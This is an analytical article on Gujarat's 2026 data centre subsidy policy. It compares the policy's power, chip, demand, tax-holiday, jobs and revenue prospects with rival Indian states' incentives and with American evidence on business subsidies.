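Power is the main obstacle, according to Knight Frank. India built 8,830 km of transmission lines in the financial year 2025, 42% less than planned. In the first nine months of the next year, it built 45% of that year's target. Developers also typically need up to 30 permits, which can add several months. Gujarat's promised single-window system could shorten the wait for permits, but building a power line takes much longer than getting a permit.

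### The pace needed to reach 7.5 GW by 2029

The policy appears to set no construction deadline, but IANS's headline gave 2029 as the date for the full 7.5 GW. If companies had to finish by the time the policy ends in mid-2029, they would have at most 32 months left from early December 2026. They would need to open at least

7.5 GW ÷ 32 months × 12 ≈ 2.8 GW a year.

This is more than seven times what India's main markets combined added in 2025. It would mean opening a data centre the size of Meta's about every three weeks, starting now.

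Growth in India is accelerating, so last year's figure may be too low a benchmark. Live capacity has grown by around 30% a year over the past five years. At that rate, the seven markets would add 3 GW in four years, reaching about 4.6 GW at the end of 2029, and would not have added 7.5 GW until 2032. To meet its 2029 target, Gujarat would have to add about two and a half times as much capacity as those markets combined.

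Individual sites can be built quickly. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months, but it used an existing factory building and relied partly on mobile gas turbines for power. Dholera has no such empty buildings, and a developer that ran on gas turbines would have trouble meeting the 51% green rule.

Reliance's two projects at Jamnagar are the only ones in Gujarat with published completion dates. Together they are due to add 288 MW by mid-2028, or 4% of the 7.5 GW target. Even if Reliance finished its first gigawatt by mid-2029, the state would have 13% of the target.

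### Chips

A building without computers uses little electricity, so it would earn little tariff subsidy. Filling all 7.5 GW with the kind of Nvidia racks described earlier would take about 62,500 racks and 4.5 million chips, and would cost nearly US$190 billion. By comparison, Knight Frank reports that the central government has provided 38,000 chips for Indian start-ups and researchers, with another 20,000 on the way.

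These numbers are an upper limit, because some of the capacity would go to ordinary cloud computing. Developers also have until 2037 to invest. Over ten years they would need about 450,000 chips a year, a large but feasible order for the world's chipmakers.

The supply of AI chips is tight at the moment. At Reliance's October results presentation, an executive from its retail business described a memory shortage that had disrupted other electronics retailers. That shortage affected phones and laptops, but AI chips need large amounts of memory from the same few manufacturers. Reliance had secured its own supplies through its relationships with major brands, and large buyers of AI chips have a similar advantage. The same executive said the rupee had fallen sharply, which makes imports more expensive, including AI chips, which suppliers price in dollars.

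American export policy is another risk, because the leading AI chips come from American companies. A rule that the US government withdrew in May 2025, before it took full effect, would have limited how many India could buy. A developer with a tenant like Meta, which buys chips in huge quantities for its sites around the world, would be much less exposed to all these risks than one that has to buy its own chips.

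### Customers

Demand exceeds supply in much of India. Customers signed leases for 447 MW in 2025, more than developers built. They have now leased just over 2 GW in total, but only 1.6 GW is live, so customers are waiting for several hundred megawatts to be built. Vacancy rates are often below 10% in the main cities.

At the 2025 rate, leasing 7.5 GW would take nearly 17 years. Unmet demand is also uneven between cities. In 2025, most leases for AI computing were in Mumbai, while an average of 23% of capacity in Hyderabad stood empty because developers had opened new space faster than customers took it. The same could happen in Dholera on a much larger scale.

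KPMG expects India's data centre market to grow from US$1.7 billion in the financial year 2026 to US$6.8 billion in 2030, or about 41% a year. Dividing the first figure by India's 1.6 GW of capacity gives annual revenue of roughly US$1.1 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 7.5 GW in Gujarat would earn about US$8 billion a year, more than KPMG forecasts for the whole country in 2030. The comparison is rough, because KPMG's figures probably leave out sites that companies build for their own use, but it suggests that Gujarat could not fill 7.5 GW by 2030 with ordinary Indian tenants.

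Modhwadia argues that the demand already exists. The minister told the Assembly that India generates about 20% of the world's data but stores only 2 to 2.5% of it. If India's share of data centre capacity matched its share of data generated, it would need 20% of the world's 122 GW, or about 24 GW, which happens to match the proposals in Gujarat. India's new data protection rules give the argument some support because they require companies to keep certain data in the country. But storing data takes far less electricity than training AI models. Demand for computing also depends on what customers can pay, and Indian users generate far less revenue per person than American ones.

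The largest projects will therefore depend on a few companies that serve the whole world, such as Meta, or have a vast user base of their own, such as Reliance. Reliance had 524 million mobile and broadband customers in March 2026 and plans to offer AI services in 22 Indian languages. It is the only one of the seven named applicants with a publicly confirmed customer for a new data centre in Gujarat. A signed lease would be much better evidence that the others intend to build than a memorandum would.

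## Rival offers and what states gain from them

Meta's data centre shows that a global company may come to Gujarat without a state subsidy. Such companies can also choose among several other Indian states, and the tax break that matters most to them comes from the central government, so it is the same in every state.

### The national tax holiday

A foreign company that uses servers in India risks Indian tax on its profits from sales to customers elsewhere. Tax authorities can treat the servers as part of the company's business in India and tax a share of its profits. If they attributed US$200 million of a cloud company's yearly profit to a data centre at Dholera, for example, the tax at India's 35% rate for foreign companies would be US$70 million.

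The 2026-27 budget largely removed this risk. The government's explanation, reproduced in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, describes an exemption for income that a foreign company earns in India "by way of procuring data centre services". The company must not own or operate any of the data centre's infrastructure, and it must sell to users in India through an Indian reseller. The exemption runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2047, which is 21 tax years according to Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026), although Gujarat's ministers speak of 20.

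The Indian data centre company and the reseller still pay the usual tax on their profits, according to Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). A data centre company that belongs to the same group as its foreign customer could avoid this tax by undercharging that customer. The tax department will therefore accept its accounts without a detailed check if it declares a profit of 15% on its costs. A company with costs of ₹1,000 crore a year would declare a profit of ₹150 crore and pay about ₹38 crore in tax at a 25% rate.

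Parliament loosened the conditions in August 2026. Until then, the central government had to approve the foreign company and the data centre by official notification, and an Indian company had to own the building. PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* reports that the bill dropped both notification requirements and allowed the Indian company to lease the data centre. The president signed it on 17 August, according to Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent*. At Jamnagar, for example, an Indian subsidiary of Meta could now lease the site from Reliance and operate it without breaking the ownership rule.

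ProKerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, welcomed the bill and argued against tying the exemption to investment or capacity targets. The government can still add such targets, because Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) requires a data centre to meet "such other conditions as may be prescribed".

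Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026) point out in *Rewiring digital nexus* that the law leaves several questions open. The wording is awkward because buying data centre services is an expense, while a cloud company earns its income from what it sells. It is also uncertain whether the exemption would help Meta. The Press Information Bureau describes a benefit for cloud providers, but the law refers to foreign companies in general, and Meta would probably use Jamnagar mainly for its own services.

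If L&T built a campus at Dholera, its foreign tenant would get the tax exemption, but L&T would pay tax as usual. W.Media's report on Gujarat's policy, citing the chief minister's office, described the exemption as a holiday for "global data center infrastructure providers". The exemption is also not part of Gujarat's own offer, since the tenant would get it in Mumbai or Visakhapatnam too.

Indian cloud companies complained that the budget favoured their foreign competitors, because an Indian company that serves customers abroad from the same building pays Indian tax on its profits. After the operators Yotta and ESDS objected, the national IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised domestic operators the same tax benefits, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*. The August amendments did not obviously keep that promise, since, according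 to the government's explanation, the normal rules still apply to Indian data centre companies.

### The unfinished national policy

India's electronics and IT ministry published a draft national data centre policy in 2020, but IBA confirmed in August 2026 that the government had still not issued a final version. The draft proposes faster permits, special economic zones for data centres and support for Indian equipment makers. The central government has already adopted another of its proposals by classing data centres as infrastructure, which gives developers easier access to long-term loans.

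In October 2025, The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google's Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* reported that a later version under discussion might exempt data centres from tax for up to 20 years if they met certain targets. Unlike the tax holiday for foreign customers, this exemption could directly help developers such as L&T. They could probably combine it with Gujarat's subsidies, because the state allows central benefits on top of its own.

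None of the reported proposals would limit what the states can offer. The European Union restricts the subsidies its members pay to companies, partly to stop them outbidding each other. India has no similar system for its states.

### What other states offer

The table compares Gujarat with five of its competitors. Uttar Pradesh's terms come from its *UP Data Centre Policy 2026*, and Haryana's from The Tribune's *Haryana cabinet clears 10 new industrial policies*. For Andhra Pradesh, the table shows the package the state approved for Google. Several projects in the last column are still only plans or preliminary agreements.

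| State | Minimum size | Capital subsidy | Power terms | Green condition | Total limit | Large project attracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat (2026) | 150 MW of IT load | 2.5%, only at Dholera | ₹1 a unit and duty refund, 20 years | 51% | 75% of eligible investment, at most ₹45,000 crore | Reliance, 1 GW, announced before the policy |
| Andhra Pradesh (Google, 2025) | Individual terms | 10% of plant and machinery, at most about ₹2,130 crore | ₹1 a unit for up to 15 years, at most ₹4,800 crore | None reported | ₹22,002 crore | Google, 1 GW |
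| Maharashtra (June 2026) | 500 MW and ₹30,000 crore | 75% of eligible investment for projects of ₹60,000 crore or more | ₹1 a unit for 10 years, or 20 years from ₹60,000 crore | 51% | Not given | Lodha, ₹30,000 crore |
| Tamil Nadu (2021) | Not given | Up to half the cost of 10 acres of land | Electricity tax subsidy, 5 years | 30% | Not given | Not given |
| Uttar Pradesh (July 2026) | 40 MW for a "park", 2 MW for a smaller "unit" | Units only: 7%, normally at most ₹20 crore | 50-100% off state transmission charges, 25 years | None, but small bonuses | Individual terms above 500 MW | Six parks in operation |
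| Haryana (May 2026) | 10 MW for these terms | 20%, at most ₹25 crore | Help with running costs, at most ₹8 crore a year | None reported | Not given | Anant Raj, ₹20,000 crore |

Gujarat's terms closely resemble those Maharashtra adopted exactly a month earlier. Besides the matches in the table, the two states offer the same interest subsidy, and Maharashtra's best terms begin at ₹60,000 crore, which is also Gujarat's limit on eligible investment. Gujarat very probably considered Maharashtra's resolution when it set its own terms.

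The states differ most in the size of project they accept. At ₹80 crore per megawatt, the average in Gujarat's forecast, a project would need about 750 MW to meet Maharashtra's ₹60,000 crore minimum. A 300 MW project would get 20 years of subsidised electricity in Gujarat but would not qualify for Maharashtra's scheme. L&T Vyoma's 250 MW campus would also be too small for that scheme.

Maharashtra's offer to the largest projects could be more generous on paper. Power Peak Digest describes its 75% as a subsidy in its own right, while in Gujarat the 75% is only a ceiling on other subsidies. But Maharashtra has traditionally tied such subsidies to the SGST a company pays on sales within the state. If it does so here, a data centre that serves foreign customers would receive little, since exports carry no GST.

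Maharashtra also has the customers. Construction World's *Maharashtra Allows Data Centres to Generate Green Power* puts the state's share of India's data centres at nearly 60%, which fits Knight Frank's figures for Mumbai and Pune. Developers there include the property company Lodha, which signed a preliminary agreement for a data centre park at Palava, near Mumbai, according to Realty & More's *Maharashtra Govt and Lodha Developers sign Rs 30K-Crore MoU* (2025).

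Uttar Pradesh and Haryana designed their standard terms for smaller sites. Uttar Pradesh pays a park at most ₹50 crore towards loan interest, plus up to ₹20 crore in bonuses for AI chips, efficient cooling and green power. A 150 MW site in Gujarat would receive almost twice as much every year from the tariff subsidy. For a large site, Uttar Pradesh's discounts on land and transmission charges are worth more, and the state cabinet can agree special terms for projects above 500 MW. Haryana's biggest reported pledge, from the developer Anant Raj, dates from the launch of the state's new industrial policies, according to Newswav's *Haryana rolls out new industrial policy, bets on Gurugram*.

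Uttar Pradesh has stricter rules on delivery, however. A developer must open within three years of approval, or five if it commits to 200 MW, and a park receives no money until 40 MW is running. The state must also check that there is enough water before it allots land. The published summaries of Gujarat's policy don't mention a water check.

Uttar Pradesh's earlier policy, which expired in January 2026, shows that incentives can be slow to produce working data centres. In 2021 the state set a target of 900 MW, and developers committed to 644 MW, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Uttar Pradesh government targets 2 GW additional data centre capacity by 2030*. But the Delhi region, where most of the state's data centres are, had only 175 MW in operation at the end of 2025. Even if all of that were in Uttar Pradesh, it would be less than a fifth of the target.

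### Was Gujarat's policy the first?

Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu both had data centre policies in 2021, so Deputy Chief Minister Sanghavi was wrong to say on 9 July that "Gujarat is the first state to officially launch a Data Centre Policy," a remark reported in *Gujarat Data Centre Policy 2026-29*. Uttar Pradesh notified its second policy the same day. ThePrint reported that a Haryana policy offered a 20-year exemption from electricity duty to data centres as small as 1 MW.

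Maharashtra had a policy only for very large green data centres before Gujarat did. Its 2024 scheme required at least 500 MW per park and 100% green power. The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra cabinet approves green integrated data centre parks* reported at the time that Maharashtra would be the first state with a special policy for such parks, which is much better supported than the claim that Gujarat was first.

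### What Google was offered at Visakhapatnam

Google's planned 1 GW data centre in Andhra Pradesh is about the size of the average proposal in Gujarat. In October 2025 Andhra Pradesh's cabinet approved up to ₹22,002 crore of incentives for Raiden Infotech, Google's Indian subsidiary, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). That is 25% of the ₹87,520 crore the company planned to invest. The state offered 480 acres of land at a 25% discount and set aside up to 15 acres more for a submarine cable landing station.

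The electricity subsidy is ₹1 a unit, like Gujarat's, but is capped at ₹4,800 crore. A site like the 1 GW example would reach that cap in just over five years. Google can claim the subsidy for its first 10 years of operation and for another five only if it reaches the promised investment and capacity. Gujarat appears to attach neither condition to its own subsidy.

Gujarat could pay the 1 GW data centre in the example up to ₹43,600 crore, about twice Andhra Pradesh's limit. Slow payment narrows the gap, but a company that cared only about subsidies would still choose Gujarat. If Andhra Pradesh paid its ₹22,002 crore evenly over 15 years, the present value at 8% would be about ₹12,600 crore, compared with ₹21,400 crore in Gujarat.

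But subsidies may not have been the deciding factor in Google's choice of Andhra Pradesh. The state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, credits the speed of its government. Lokmat Times' *Google will change Vizag’s landscape like Microsoft transformed Hyderabad* (2025) reports that Lokesh first met Google in September 2024 and showed its team the land. The two sides signed a preliminary agreement 13 months later. Construction formally began in April 2026 with a foundation ceremony, where Panda interviewed Lokesh for *‘NaMo for us means Naidu and Modi’* (2026).

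Google also wanted changes in state and national law. Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu, whose party is allied with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's, took these requests to the central government. According to CIO Insider's *Google to Invest $10 Billion in Data Center in South India* (2025), Lokesh said the central government had confirmed how it would tax the data centre and ruled out backdated tax. The budget introduced the national tax holiday less than four months after the agreement. Google's requests probably helped shape it. If so, Andhra Pradesh's lobbying also removed an obstacle for Gujarat.

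Power is more likely than water to be what attracts data centres to Visakhapatnam. An Andhra Pradesh official told The News Minute that abundant river water was the main reason they were coming, but AdaniConneX plans to cool its sites there with air and use almost no fresh water. The three sites require 2,091 MW of electricity, according to state filings cited in Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1 GW Data-Centre Cluster*. That is well above the 1.3 GW that the 1 GW example draws at full power, so Google probably wanted spare connections or room to expand. The substation planned for Dholera could not supply 2,091 MW.

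These explanations come from the winning state's politicians and officials, who have good reason to praise their own work. They are still useful to Gujarat because most of what they describe is hard to put in a subsidy policy. A higher subsidy rate per unit does not give a company a prepared site, a large grid connection or quick answers on tax.

Companies can pursue data centre projects in more than one state. Reliance has signed a preliminary agreement for a 1 GW data centre in Andhra Pradesh, which Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre* describes as a twin of its Jamnagar campus. Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* reports that the land for Google's project there has passed to Adani Infra. Adani Infra is also among Gujarat's applicants. Reliance and Adani can therefore compare the two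 states' terms in detail.

### How many permanent jobs

Gujarat appears to have published an investment forecast for its policy but no job forecast. Uttar Pradesh requires applicants to estimate how many people they will employ.

Maharashtra's 2024 scheme offers the best Indian comparison. The Free Press Journal reported that the state expected about 500 direct jobs for highly skilled workers, and 3,000 indirect ones, from investment of ₹1.6 lakh crore. There were to be three parks of at least 500 MW each, according to Construction World's *Maharashtra to make Rs 1.6 trillion Green Integrated Data Centre Parks*. This gives

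500 jobs ÷ 1,500 MW × 100 ≈ 33 direct jobs per 100 MW,

and 200 indirect ones. This is a forecast rather than a count, but a government promoting a scheme has little reason to understate its jobs.

Evidence from the United States suggests a somewhat higher number. In 2024, JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre building employed about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. If such a building holds 50 MW, that is about 100 jobs per 100 MW. About 1,500 people work on the building at the height of construction, but most leave within a year or two.

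At these two rates, the full 7.5 GW in Gujarat would employ 2,500 to 7,500 people permanently. If the state's subsidies reached ₹3.3 lakh crore over 20 years, each job would cost ₹44 crore to ₹132 crore (roughly US$5 million to US$14 million). Including Maharashtra's indirect jobs would lower the cost to about ₹19 crore per job. A 1 GW data centre might employ 330 to 1,000 people, a small fraction of the 10,000 that Gujarat's general industrial policy requires for an investment of that size.

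Lokesh has made much larger claims for Google's project. He expects it to create 1.88 lakh (188,000) jobs and add ₹48,000 crore to the local economy in five years, with a "25 times multiplier effect". That is 18,800 jobs per 100 MW, about 80 times Maharashtra's forecast even with indirect jobs included. Lokesh did not explain how he reached these numbers. The jobs figure presumably includes jobs in construction and at many companies that might later move to the city. The multiplier cannot refer to Google's investment, because ₹48,000 crore is about a third of US$15 billion.

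### Taxes, suppliers and control of computing

Jobs are a weak argument for subsidising data centres, so supporters also point to later tax revenue. The Free Press Journal reported that Maharashtra expected continuing income from direct and indirect taxes after its incentives ended. A state's share of this revenue depends on which government collects each tax.

Company income tax goes to the central government, which passes 41% of its shareable taxes to the states. Gujarat's portion of that is less than 4%, so the state gets back about ₹1.50 of every ₹100 a data centre at Dholera pays in this tax. The state share of GST on data centre services generally goes to the state where the customer is, so if a bank in Mumbai rents computers at Dholera, Maharashtra receives it. If the customer is abroad, India collects no GST.

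In the 1 GW example, Gujarat would keep the electricity duty of ₹820 crore a year only from the 21st year. Even if the site then ran forever, that income would be worth about ₹2,200 crore today at a discount rate of 8%, or about ₹6,400 crore if electricity prices rose by 3% a year. Both figures are far below the subsidies' present value of ₹21,400 crore. Property tax and GST on local purchases would add some revenue but are unlikely to close the gap.

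Orders for suppliers are a better argument for Gujarat. Data centres buy cement, cables, transformers and cooling equipment, which many Indian companies can supply. The green power rule also creates work, because meeting it with solar alone would take about 18 GW of panels, worth roughly ₹72,000 crore at ₹4 crore per megawatt, and Gujarat already has solar factories. However, most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on imported chips.

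Supporters also want India to have its own computing capacity so that it does not depend on foreign data centres. Machines in India are under Indian law, and keeping them there makes it easier to keep sensitive data in the country. But foreign companies can still control the computing, even in a building that an Indian company owns. An "Indian company" under the tax rules can be a foreign group's subsidiary, as Raiden Infotech is, and Meta will use Jamnagar for its worldwide operations. Ummid's *Modi Govt's Push for Data Centres* (2026) argues that the industry must remain accountable to society and the environment as it grows.

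Gujarat could get a more direct return on its money by asking data centres to reserve 1% of their AI chips for universities and small companies at a low price. If data centres filled the whole 7.5 GW with AI chips, that share would be about 45,000 chips, more than the 38,000 the central government has provided for the country's researchers and start-ups. No such condition appears in the published summaries of the policy.

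### When states bid against each other

Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, asked whether any state could afford what Andhra Pradesh had offered Google. Kharge told The News Minute that Andhra Pradesh owed nearly ₹10 lakh crore and that its revenue deficit had risen from 2.65% to 3.61% of the state's output in a year. Karnataka offers much less. For example, it refunds part of the cost of green power, up to ₹1.25 crore over five years. Lokesh, Andhra Pradesh's IT minister, replied that Karnataka was jealous. "When states compete, India wins," he has since said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Speed Is Andhra Pradesh’s Investment Edge, IT Minister Lokesh Says*.

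Competition between states is useful when they issue permits faster or build better grids, which also help other businesses. The argument for competing with cash is less convincing. Suppose a company has decided to build in western India and slightly prefers Maharashtra. Gujarat offers ₹20,000 crore to change its mind, and Maharashtra matches the offer. The company builds where it would have built anyway, at a cost of ₹20,000 crore to Maharashtra's taxpayers.

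In October 2025, The News Minute listed Maharashtra's electricity subsidy as ₹1 a unit for five years. Eight months later, the state was offering it to the largest projects for 20 years and had halved its green requirement. Gujarat then offered similar terms to much smaller projects. Power Peak Digest reports that Maharashtra also applied its new terms to parks it had already approved. Because those developers had accepted the old terms, much of the extra money may have brought no new investment, unless it saved projects that would otherwise have stalled.

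No independent study appears to have tested how many Indian data centre projects come only because of subsidies. In a 2018 review of American research on business incentives of all kinds, the economist Timothy Bartik concluded that they changed the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that received them. If 25% of Gujarat's 7.5 GW, the top of that range, came because of the subsidies, each job the policy created would cost four times the figures above.

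JLARC reached a very different estimate for data centres, judging in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received Virginia's sales tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Data centres are easier to move than most businesses, and their owners replace expensive computers every few years, so a tax on equipment matters a great deal. Many other American states also offered similar exemptions, so Virginia would have struggled to compete without one. Such a subsidy can win investment for one state while wasting money for the states as a whole.

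Even with that high estimate, JLARC's economic modelling suggested that Virginia got back about 48 cents in state taxes for each dollar of tax it gave up. Virginia's counties do much better because they tax the computers every year. Indian cities tax land and buildings but not servers, so Gujarat should not expect the same local revenue.

The cost of incentives can also grow faster than governments expect. Good Jobs First, an American group that tracks and criticises business subsidies, reported in 2025 that Texas had raised its estimate of one year's data centre tax breaks from US$130 million to US$1 billion in less than two years. Gujarat's 7.5 GW limit protects it from an increase that large, provided the state does not raise the limit when more companies apply.

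While defending the national tax holiday in Parliament, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman pointed to nearly US$70 billion of data centre investment already under way in India, according to Digital Terminal's *Lok Sabha Passes Finance Bill Backing $70 Billion Data Centre Investment Push*. Developers had started those projects without knowing that the holiday was coming.

Gujarat subsidises data centres for AI training and for domestic services at the same rate, but the argument for subsidies is strongest for projects that could easily go abroad. An AI company can train models in Malaysia or the Gulf almost as well as in Gujarat, so an Indian subsidy might persuade it to choose India. A data centre for Indian banks and shoppers has to be in or near India anyway, so a subsidy mostly affects which state gets it.
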